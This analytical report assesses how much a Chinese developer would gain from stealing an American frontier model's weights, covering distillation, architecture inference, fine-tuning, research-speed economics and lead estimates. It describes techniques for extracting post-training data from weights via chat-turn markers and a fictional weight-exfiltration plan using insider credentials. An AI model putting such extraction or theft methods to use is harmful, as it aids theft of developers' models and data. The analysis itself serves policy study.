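Long tasks are the other weak point. Li and colleagues had a student write the beginning of a solution and the teacher finish it. When the student had written 1,000 tokens, this raised the success rate by 37 percentage points. After 16,000 tokens, the gain was only 2 points, because the teacher had to continue reasoning it would never have produced itself. Training worked best on answers of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens and became unstable at 10,000 and above. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) describes the same decline in the teacher's guidance.

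Agents often work through hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the Chinese models in the AI Security Institute's July study fell furthest behind on long attacks on networks. For such tasks, a thief would probably have to train the student on complete examples written by the teacher. An API account can supply those too, except for the hidden reasoning, so on long tasks stolen weights would lose much of the advantage that on-policy distillation gives them on short ones.

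## What could engineers learn from the weights, or build on them?

Engineers with a stolen American model could read most of its design from the files and probably recover some of the examples its developer used in post-training. They would learn much less about how the developer prepared its data or ran its training. They would gain more by training the model further than by studying it, because they could skip pre-training, the stage that chip controls slow down most.

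### Reading the design

A weights file is a collection of named tables of numbers. Engineers can work out most of the model's design from the tables' names, shapes and number formats. Kimi K3 is a convenient example because Moonshot AI has published the details.

| Feature | Kimi K3 | Where an engineer would look |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 93 | Count the repeating groups of tables |
| Experts in a layer | 896, plus 2 that every token uses | Count the tables in one layer |
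| Attention design | 69 layers of one type, 24 of another | Compare table names and shapes between layers |
| Vocabulary | About 160,000 tokens | Count the rows of the table that holds the tokens |
| Precision | 4 bits for most weights | Read the number format |
| Experts each token uses | 16 | Configuration file, or trial and error |
| Activation function | A formula called SiTU-GLU | Configuration file and model code |

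The weights contain no tables for the last two features. If the configuration file were missing, engineers could run the model with 8, 16 and 32 experts per token and keep the setting that predicted ordinary text best. An activation function, a simple formula that the network applies between its tables, would be harder to guess if the developer had invented it.

The design could be valuable in itself. Moonshot says K3's design has about 2.5 times the overall scaling efficiency of its predecessor, K2. If an American developer had found an equally large improvement, a Chinese company that copied it might train a model of a given quality with 40% of the chips it would otherwise need. But Chinese developers have had strong reasons to make their designs efficient, so it is not clear that American designs are more efficient.

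OpenAI's disclosures suggest that it values its training data more than its model design. The model card for gpt-oss, a set of open-weight models it released in 2025, specifies the attention layers down to the number of heads and gives the exact vocabulary size, but describes the training text only in general terms. Legal caution could also explain why OpenAI disclosed less about the data.

### Recovering the training material

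The weights contain traces of the training text. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* looks for them in the embedding table, which has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Developers commonly shrink all the weights slightly at each training step, so the author expected the rows for tokens that never appeared in the training text to end up small. Some of the largest rows belonged to phrases from Chinese gambling and pornographic websites.

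GPT-5 uses the same vocabulary, so the author asked it to translate 50 such tokens. It translated some of them correctly every time, which suggests that its training text had contained them. The open weights of one model had provided a clue about a closed one. A commenter objected that the size of a row depends on several things, and that only controlled tests could separate them. Even if the inference is right, a competitor could do little with the knowledge that a model had seen a few spam phrases.

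Post-training data is a better target because there is much less of it and developers choose it with care. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, exploited the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, which developers usually add only in post-training. When the researchers gave a model only the marker that opens a user's turn, it generated a question and an answer much like an example from its post-training.

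They sampled a million such texts from OLMo 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, and searched its public training data for the closest match to each. They found almost no copies when comparing letter by letter, but at least ten times as many when comparing by meaning. One generated multiple-choice maths problem had the same question and correct answer as a training example and differed mainly in its wrong answers.

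The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 930,000 recovered examples and compared it with one trained on the original data, to test whether the recovered data was useful. The model trained on recovered data scored 60.5% against 61.2% on a test of general knowledge and 78.5% against 73.8% on school maths. It did worse on harder maths (17% against 21%) and much worse at following precise instructions (50% against 66%). The researchers also recovered 57,000 maths questions from a small model trained on them with reinforcement learning. A new model trained on the recovered questions achieved most of the original model's performance.

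This method works with stolen weights but not with an ordinary account, because the developer's software inserts the markers for account holders. The material would be of limited value to a thief, who could already use the weights to write as many teaching examples as they liked. They would mainly learn which subjects the developer had chosen to train the model on. The method also recovers only text, so a thief could not use it to rebuild a whole reinforcement-learning task for a programming agent, which usually includes a working copy of some software and tests that check the result.

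Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, took a different approach. They searched public text for documents that would have the same effect on a model as its secret fine-tuning data. Their method needs the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. The difference between the two sets is the direction in which the secret data moved the weights. For each public document, a program estimates the direction in which training on it would move them. The program then picks documents one at a time to make their combined effect match the real one:

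$$\max_{B} \sum_{x \in B} g(x) \cdot (\theta_{\text{after}} - \theta_{\text{before}})$$

Here *B* is the set of chosen documents, *g(x)* is the change that document *x* would cause, and *θ* stands for the weights.

In one test, a small model had been trained on the secret data to sort news articles into four topics. A new model trained on Wikipedia passages chosen by the program got 80% right, compared with 66% for one trained on random passages and 88% for one trained on the real data. The method did worse on harder tasks. With fourteen categories, the chosen passages raised the score from 40% to 60%, while the real data gave 88%.

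The chosen passages were hardly more similar to the secret data than random passages were, so the method found workable substitutes for the data rather than recovering it.

A thief would have trouble using this method on a leading American model. Morris and colleagues tested models of up to 3 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned on 10,000 short texts. A leading model may be a thousand times larger, and its post-training includes long reinforcement learning as well as training on examples. The thief would also need a copy of the model from before post-training, which would not be on the servers that answer customers.

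### What the file leaves out

K3 also shows that much of a developer's work is not in the weights. According to CodePointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot separately published low-level chip code for its new attention design, software that balances work between chips, and a system for running reinforcement-learning tasks. Moonshot used 51 million small virtual machines for those tasks. An American developer would keep its equivalents on different computers from the weights, along with the programs that collect, filter and mix its training text.

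Failed experiments leave no trace in the finished model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one. Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, tried a fast approximate form of division while training a coding model. In one 4-bit number format, the shortcut made training break down after about a hundred steps, but in an 8-bit format it did no harm. A competitor with Composer 2's weights would see only the result of the run that worked, and might repeat the mistake.

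Banerjee concludes that stolen weights reveal the architecture "but not much else". He makes an exception for a model trained on the developer's internal documents, because a thief could ask it about them. A commenter on his post doubted that training data includes a developer's secret methods, or that a thief could extract them by prompting. The commenter did think that engineers might work out some of the training data from the weights.

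The experiments on small models support the commenter's claim about training data, at least for post-training. Whether a model would know its developer's secrets probably depends on who was meant to use it. A company would be careless to put its methods into a model that it sells, since customers could ask about them. But a model for its own researchers would be more helpful if it knew the company's code. Cursor chose its starting model partly by testing how well each candidate predicted Cursor's own code. Banerjee's exception is therefore most plausible for an unreleased internal model, which would also be the most attractive kind to steal.

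Banerjee adds that an intruder who could take the weights would probably have taken many of the secrets as well. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, treats theft of weights and theft of secrets separately because they differ so much in size. He assumes that stealing the weights means moving about 2 terabytes, while a spy who wanted a month's research insights would need only about 1 kilobyte. Dean describes the difference as "around a million times", but 2 terabytes is about two billion times 1 kilobyte.

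Secrets are much harder to protect because they contain so little data. A company can limit how much data leaves its data centres, but Dean estimates that about 1,000 employees at a leading American developer have broad access to its research insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. A competitor could also hire those employees.

Stolen weights would save a Chinese developer, once, the computing power needed to build a model of that quality. Stolen secrets would make its own chips more productive each time it trained a new model. A secret that halved the computing power needed for training would help training as much as doubling the number of chips. But secrets are of little use to a company that would still have too few chips for a large training run, while weights would give it the finished model at once.

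### Training the stolen model further

A company can train a stolen model further, which changes its weights, whereas distillation transfers the model's abilities to a different model. The company can continue pre-training on text about a particular subject, fine-tune on a smaller set of worked examples, or do more reinforcement learning. A Chinese company might use these methods, for example, to teach the model about Chinese industrial software or make it better at finding security flaws.

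The company saves the computation it doesn't have to repeat. Cunningham estimates that K3's final training run took 2.4 × 10^25 operations, assuming that K3 trained on 35 trillion tokens, as Meituan's LongCat did. Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used, so the actual number of operations could be considerably higher or lower.

His 49-day run on 50,000 Ascends would take 30 days on about 81,000 chips, or 90 days on about 27,000. The whole development programme would take at least five times as much computing power as the final run.

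| | Model like Kimi K3 | Model that needed 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 2.5 million chip-days | About 100 million chip-days |
| The same, on 50,000 Ascends | 49 days | More than 5 years |
| Whole programme | At least 12 million chip-days | About 500 million chip-days |
| The same, on 50,000 Ascends | At least 8 months | About 27 years |

Since Chinese companies can already start from K3, theft would save them computing power only if the stolen model were better than any open-weight one. If its advantage came from a very large pre-training run, the saving would be enormous, because no Chinese company could repeat that run on Huawei chips in a reasonable time. If it came mostly from post-training, a Chinese company could get some of that advantage by post-training K3 further.

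### What Cursor did with Kimi K2.5

The best evidence about building on another company's weights comes from Cursor, an American company that started with a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Cursor continued pre-training it on a large, mostly code dataset, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks. On Cursor's own test, the resulting model, Composer 2, scored 61.3, compared with 36.0 for K2.5, 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for GPT-5.4.

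Those scores overstate Composer 2's gain, because Cursor made the test from its own engineers' work and trained the model in the same software environment. The gain was smaller on public tests. When Cursor tested both models on a set of programming problems in several languages, Composer 2 scored 73.7 and K2.5 scored 65.1, but Moonshot had reported 73.0 for K2.5. On a test of command-line work, the score rose more clearly, from 47.3 to 61.7.

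Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, wrote that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base, according to Digital Applied (2026). Cursor's further training therefore used about three times as much computing power as Moonshot had used to train K2.5. For its next model, Composer 2.5, Cursor started from K2.5 again and used 25 times as many artificial tasks. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of the total computing power at 85%.

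Robinson's ratio gives a rough estimate of how much computing a thief would need for a similar effort. Digital Applied reports that Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which would take about 3 × 10^24 operations, at six per active parameter per token. If K2.5 took about as much, Cursor used about 9 × 10^24 operations on Composer 2. A stolen model with 100 billion active parameters would need about three times as many for the same amount of practice. At the speed Cunningham assumes for pre-training, this would take 2.9 million Ascend chip-days, or about six months on DeepSeek's 16,000 chips.

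A company that wanted to improve a stolen model as much as Cursor improved K2.5 might use about as many chip-days as K3's final pre-training run did. That would be less than 1% of the chip-days needed for a programme to build a model with a final run of 10^27 operations.

Smaller changes need much less training. Feng and Bertoncini (2026), in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, trained K3 on a difficult coding task for 50 steps of reinforcement learning. Within a day, it matched the performance that a model about a tenth of its size had reached after several days of training.

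Cursor's case also suggests that a stolen model's origin would be hard to hide. Cursor did not say at first that it had built Composer 2 on K2.5. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that this came out after Moonshot employees examined the model. Outsiders recognised the base even though three-quarters of the computing power came from Cursor. Moonshot later said that the use was authorised, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced.

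The gains a company can get from one set of weights also seem limited. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing power. Cursor presumably expects this to achieve more than a third round of training on K2.5 would. A Chinese company that reached the same point would again need the large cluster that chip controls deny it.

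### Why post-training suits Chinese chips

Huawei's chips lag Nvidia's by much less in inference than in large training runs. Reinforcement learning is mostly inference, as are other parts of post-training, such as grading answers and generating synthetic examples. Fine-tuning and continued pre-training are harder on Chinese hardware because the chips have to calculate changes to the weights and synchronise them at every step.

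The copies of the model that generate attempts don't need fast links to one another or to the chips that update the weights. Cursor ran them in data centres across the United States and Europe. After each step, the training cluster uploaded only the changes to the weights to shared storage, and each data centre downloaded them from there. For a model with a trillion parameters, the changes came to a few gigabytes.

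A Chinese company could use the same arrangement with mixed hardware, generating the attempts on H20s alongside Ascends and other Chinese chips, and updating the weights on a smaller cluster of matching chips. This would make use of chips that cannot work together on pre-training. But different chips round numbers differently, and in a mixture-of-experts model a tiny difference can send a token to different experts. Cursor had to record which experts each token used during generation and make the training cluster use the same ones. The differences would probably be larger with chips from several makers.

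Cursor's results don't prove that all this would work in China, because Cursor trained on Nvidia's B300s with code it wrote specially for them. Meituan's LongCat is better evidence that Chinese chips can handle the synchronised part of the work.

### The cost of an unfamiliar design

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. K3's published file is 1.56 terabytes, but Feng and Bertoncini's full training checkpoint was about 28 terabytes. Training software keeps a more precise copy of each weight, along with running averages that determine how much to change that weight at the next step. Much of this data can stay in a server's ordinary memory, but engineers have to write software that moves it to and from the chips quickly.

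With the obvious code, the intermediate results of K3's activation function would also have filled more than 100 gigabytes of fast memory on each chip. Feng and Bertoncini wrote a replacement that saved about 90 gigabytes, a third of the memory on a B300. An Ascend 950DT has only 144 gigabytes, so engineers using it would need to solve this problem before they could train at a similar scale.

Feng and Bertoncini also found a fault that produced no error message. K3 multiplies two sets of weights together to decide how much to draw on each earlier layer. Software for running the model does this once, when it loads the weights, and stores the result. That is safe for ordinary use, but reinforcement learning keeps changing the weights, so the stored result went out of date and the model generated its practice attempts with a mixture of old and new weights. They fixed this by recalculating the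 result after every update.

They had Moonshot's technical report and public code to help them understand the design. Engineers with a stolen American model would have no equivalent report or code unless they had stolen those too, and they would have to adapt the model to Huawei's chips at the same time. If training then went badly, they might not know whether the cause was the chips, their own software or a misunderstanding of the design.

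## Would a stolen model speed up Chinese AI research?

A stolen model would probably speed up a Chinese developer's research, but by much less than it raised researchers' productivity, because AI research also needs chips for experiments. If the model made each researcher five times as productive, research might go 1.7 to 2.2 times as fast. If Chinese models already made each researcher three times as productive, the stolen model would speed up research by only 10% to 30%. These figures come from a simple formula, and the main attempt to estimate its key number produced two contradictory answers.

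### Why a thief might want an unreleased model

Most uses of a stolen model bring a fixed gain, but using it for AI research could help the thief develop its next models sooner, and each of those might speed up work on the one after it. Dean expects American companies to tighten security partly because a lead in research speed can compound.

Stealing a model that is already on sale would do little to speed up Chinese AI research, because a Chinese engineer can often use it through an account without using China's scarce chips. But accounts don't give access to models that companies keep for internal use. For example, Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview in their own work before any outside company had it.

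### What American companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives the most detailed account from inside a leading company. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a later Anthropic figure on how much work AI does with little supervision. The lowest estimate of the speed-up comes from a survey of technical workers by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), written by METR staff and academic economists, reviews that survey and the others.

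| Measure | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's new code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025 | Who decided what to write, and whether it mattered |
| Code added per Anthropic engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Quality |
| Output with Mythos Preview, as 130 Anthropic research staff estimated it | Median of 4 times their output without AI | Any independent check |
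| Anthropic's research and development work that AI did with only high-level supervision | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August | How much sooner the next model arrived |
| Output with AI, as technical workers estimated it in METR's survey | 1.4 to 2 times | Any independent check |

Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa, a METR researcher, considered a case in which engineers used to spend half their time on things other than coding, such as deciding what to build. If that work strictly limits what they can finish, even instant coding could only double the code they write. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that engineers now write a lot of code that was not worth writing before.

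The fourfold estimate is also doubtful, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey and concluded that the survey was little evidence either way. The survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and METR's previous research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. A 2025 trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

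Tests with a measurable outcome are more informative. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another experiment, Claude agents studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents used about $18,000 of computing, but their method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

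Models seem to be improving more slowly at judging what to try next. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for a model from five months earlier. The test makes the models look better than they are because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had done badly.

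OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The system carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced staff can complete.

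A thief would therefore get a model that does much of the work of writing code and running experiments. The value of the theft depends on how much such a model speeds up a whole research programme, and none of these companies has published a reliable measure of its own speedup.

### Research needs chips as well as researchers

To find out whether a new training method works, researchers train models with and without it, usually small ones first and then larger ones. This takes a great deal of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. Chinese companies seem to divide their computing in similar proportions.

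Economists describe such a mix with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a standard one to AI research. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

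Here *K* is the computing power for experiments, *L* is research labour (human or AI) and *R* is the resulting research effort. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0, the scarcer input alone determines the result, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*. Above 1, labour can largely make up for missing chips, for instance if researchers design experiments so well that they need few.

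Suppose a stolen model gives a Chinese developer five times as much research labour and the developer's experiments keep the same chips, so *K* = 1 and *L* = 5. At σ = 1, research effort rises to √5, or about 2.2 times its old level. At σ = 0.5, it rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/5), or about 1.7 times. Research could never go more than twice as fast at σ = 0.5, however much labour the developer added.

| Elasticity (σ) | Five times the labour, same chips for experiments | Five times the labour, half the chips for experiments | Labour rises from three times to five times, same chips |
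|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 2.58 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

The last column is probably closest to a real theft, because Chinese developers already use their own models in research, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. If those models already triple a developer's research labour, a stolen model that raises the multiple to five speeds up research by 10% to 30% at an elasticity between 0.5 and 1. The threefold figure is an illustration, because no Chinese company has published such a figure.

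Equal weights are also a guess. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of developing a model. With a weight of one third on labour, five times the labour would make research 1.7 times as fast at σ = 1 and 1.4 times as fast at σ = 0.5.

### Can labour replace chips?

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years. If the two substitute easily, the companies should have shifted heavily towards chips. If they don't, the mix should have changed little. The estimating equation is

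$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

where *w* is the wage and *r* the price of computing. The slope was 2.58, which implies that labour replaces chips easily.

They then tried a version in which progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models. These experiments became more expensive even as chips got cheaper, because training runs kept growing. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more large experiments.

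With only 27 observations, one per company per year, the data are too thin to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one press report about OpenAI. That seems to conflict with the later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing went outside final training runs, though the two may define research differently. An error in the ratio would affect the slope only if the true ratio changed over time. The effect would be greater in the version with large experiments, where the assumption fixes the number of experiments in advance. The higher estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1, when they calculated the price of computing differently.

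Later work has not settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings "inconclusive" and suggest that companies randomly give their teams different amounts of labour and computing. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers already predict some results from very small ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that computing for experiments could be a bottleneck but leaves it out of its economic model.

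People who follow the field closely also disagree about how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses about five times as fast in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026). It puts the figure implied by another group's forecasting model at around eight. Anthropic's own estimate implies roughly forty. If overall progress moved in proportion to research effort, these guesses would correspond to elasticities of about 0.75, 0.6 and 0.5 in the formula with equal weights. This conversion is rough because progress also comes from building more data centres, but all three guesses imply that chips limit research a good deal without stopping it.

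### AI workers need chips too

Unlike human researchers, AI researchers use chips that could otherwise run experiments. If an AI worker ran day and night and processed 100 million tokens a day, one Huawei Ascend could run about one worker with the lighter stolen model (100 billion active parameters). A thousand workers would take only 4% to 7% of DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascends, and the company has just a few hundred human researchers. Ten thousand would take 40% to 70%. With the heavier model (250 billion), 10,000 workers would need more chips than DeepSeek's whole Ascend fleet. Good caching could cut all of these chip requirements several-fold.

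If AI workers increased research labour fivefold but took half the chips that had been running experiments, research would be 1.6 times as fast as before the theft at σ = 1 and slightly slower than before at σ = 0.5. A sensible developer would stop adding AI workers well before that point, so in practice the chip shortage would mean a smaller AI workforce.

American companies face the same choice with far more chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, probably from a very low level. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, nearly as much as all the chips in mainland China. Chan and colleagues calculate that once models match top human researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer could run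 the equivalent of at least millions of such researchers.

Once AI does nearly all the research work, both labour and experiments depend on chips. A company with the same model as its rival but a tenth of the chips can then run a tenth of the AI workers and a tenth of the experiments, so the formula gives it a tenth of the research effort, whatever the elasticity. Its progress might be less than ten times slower, because a very large workforce duplicates some of its own work and a company that is behind has easier discoveries left to make. But stealing the model would not remove the disadvantage in chips, which would matter more as AI took over more of the research.

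### Would the gains build on themselves?

The strongest argument for stealing a research model is that each model would help build a better one, so the thief's progress would keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong this feedback would have to be, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Making training about 15% more efficient adds roughly one point, and efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort. Each extra point must therefore raise research effort by about 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself without more chips or people.

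The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Even if researchers' output had risen fourfold since then, as Anthropic's staff estimated, the gain would be about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and do not rule out that it will soon reach 15%.

That calculation counts only the labour that AI adds. *TasteVal* (2026) measures research taste (judgement about which experiments are worth running) and estimates that the value of a given amount of experimental computing doubles for every 4.6 points. At that rate, each point would add about 15% to the effective supply of computing for experiments. If experiments carry half the weight in research, the labour and taste effects together come to about 16% or 17%, just over the threshold.

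This result is the most hopeful one for a thief with few chips. A stolen model 4.6 points better than the best Chinese one would help the thief's experiments as much as doubling its chips. But each task in *TasteVal* ran on a single H100 and gave quick, clear results. Research on the largest models uses thousands of chips at once, and a model's taste may help less there.

A shortage of chips would also make the AI's discoveries less valuable. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found better algorithms had cut the computing needed for pre-training 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models, but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. If that pattern holds, some of the best discoveries would help only in training runs larger than a Chinese developer has the chips to run.

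### The theft in *AI 2027*

The fullest account of such a theft is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional month-by-month scenario based on trends, expert comments and about 25 role-playing exercises. It shows where one set of assumptions leads, but it is not evidence that events would follow that course.

In the scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of models for AI research. In mid-2026, its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind, and China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. Chinese intelligence services believe they may get only one chance to steal OpenBrain's weights, because the company would notice the theft and tighten security. They must either steal Agent-1, which makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster, or wait for a better model.

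In the scenario "AI 2027", Chinese spies wait for a stronger model and, in February 2027, steal Agent-2, which triples the speed of algorithmic progress. They use an insider's credentials to get into about 25 servers and copy around 4% of the 3-terabyte file from each, taking all the weights in under two hours.

In the AI 2027 scenario, DeepCent has deployed the stolen model and trained it further by August. It is two months behind OpenBrain instead of six, partly because spies have also passed on algorithmic secrets. DeepCent's AI multiplies its rate of algorithmic progress by 10, while OpenBrain's newer models multiply OpenBrain's by 25. DeepCent advances at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because China has 10% of the world's computing power and OpenBrain alone has 20%. This matches the formula, which predicts that a developer with half the chips will advance at half the pace when AI does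 most of the research. AI 2027 projects that new American chip restrictions will widen the gap again.

In AI 2027, the Chinese government merges the country's AI research, and by August 2027 DeepCent has the use of almost all of China's computing power. In reality, competing companies still own separate parts of it, so a company that stole a model would have less computing power than DeepCent does in the scenario. The timing is also uncertain. AI 2027 gave 2027 as the most likely year for such advanced AI, but said that progress could be about five times slower or faster. A July 2025 update moved the median forecast a year and a half later.

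China does not steal another model in the scenario. OpenBrain closes many of its data centres' fast internet connections, and Agent-3 takes up about 10 terabytes, so a similar theft would take more than three months. A co-author later said in an online discussion that leaving out a second theft had been a toss-up, and that one was very plausible. The writing team decided against it because the American government could quickly make another theft much harder, and because China, only two or three months behind, had little to gain.

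That second reason looks weak given the scenario's own numbers. When AI makes algorithmic progress 10 to 25 times as fast, two months bring as much progress as 20 to 50 months at the ordinary pace, so a newer model would have helped DeepCent a great deal.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on a draft, disagreed with the outcome for other reasons. He now guesses that China would have stolen at least the results of Agent-3's or Agent-4's post-training, by distilling them into a model it already had, and probably the full weights as well. He has become less confident that limits on outgoing data would work, because developers are moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning and thieves might be able to compress the weights further than he had expected. He still thinks it possible, though less likely, that China would manage only one theft.

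## How long would the advantage last?

A Chinese agency that stole a model four months after its public release would be only about a month ahead of what Chinese developers could offer it without the theft. If it stole the same model three months before release, it would be about eight months ahead. Both figures assume a seven-month American lead, which is near the middle of current estimates, and two months for theft and porting. The stolen model would lose value as Chinese developers published models that were just as good.

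### Calculating the head start

The head start is the time until Chinese developers would match the stolen model on their own, less the time it takes to steal the model and get it running. In months,

$$H = L - a - d$$

where *L* is the American lead, *a* is how long the model has been public when the thief copies it, and *d* is the delay for theft and porting. For an unreleased model, *a* is negative.

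Suppose an American company releases a model in June and Chinese developers match it seven months later, in January. A thief who copies the model in October and takes two months to get it running has it working in December and gains one month (7 − 4 − 2). A thief who copies it in March, three months before release, has it running in May and gains eight months (7 + 3 − 2).

The time spies spend copying the weights shortens their head start, but the time they spend getting into a company's network before the model exists does not. Copying that took more than three months, as it would have late in the *AI 2027* scenario, would use up nearly half of the longer head start.

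### Estimates of the American lead

Most careful estimates compare the dates on which American and Chinese models reached the same level on a set of tests. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and then Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). Britain's AISI measured only hacking ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for Epoch AI, also covers only hacking. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, gave a figure in June 2026, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*.

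| Source | What it compared | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | American and Chinese models since 2023, all subjects | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Closed and open-weight models, January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026), five subjects | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking only | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in 2025 |
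| Barry | GLM-5.3 (August 2026), hacking only | 6–7 months |
| David Sacks | His own judgement | 6–9 months |

Other sources describe near parity. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart. In July, Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites), according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). The ranking is from Arena, where people compare two models' work and choose the better one.

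### Why the estimates disagree

The choice of tests matters most. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview could support almost any conclusion about the gap:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford high-school maths contest | 97.8 | 95.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| Fixing faults in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 89.6 |
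| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| Building exploits for browser flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 57.2 |

Both models answer nearly every question on the first two tests correctly, so those tests can no longer distinguish between them. The large differences are on long practical jobs, which are what someone would want a stolen model for.

Developers also choose which results to publish. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI fixed its set of tests, some of them not public, before seeing any results, and found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI is an American agency, and it ran every model with the same off-the-shelf agent software, which may not have suited V4 Pro. But it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model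 up correctly.

CAISI borrowed its scoring method from school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

where *θ* is ability and *δ* is difficulty. CAISI reports ability in points, with 400 points multiplying the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro got 800 and GPT-5.5 got 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task were about 14 times better. On a task that V4 Pro solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

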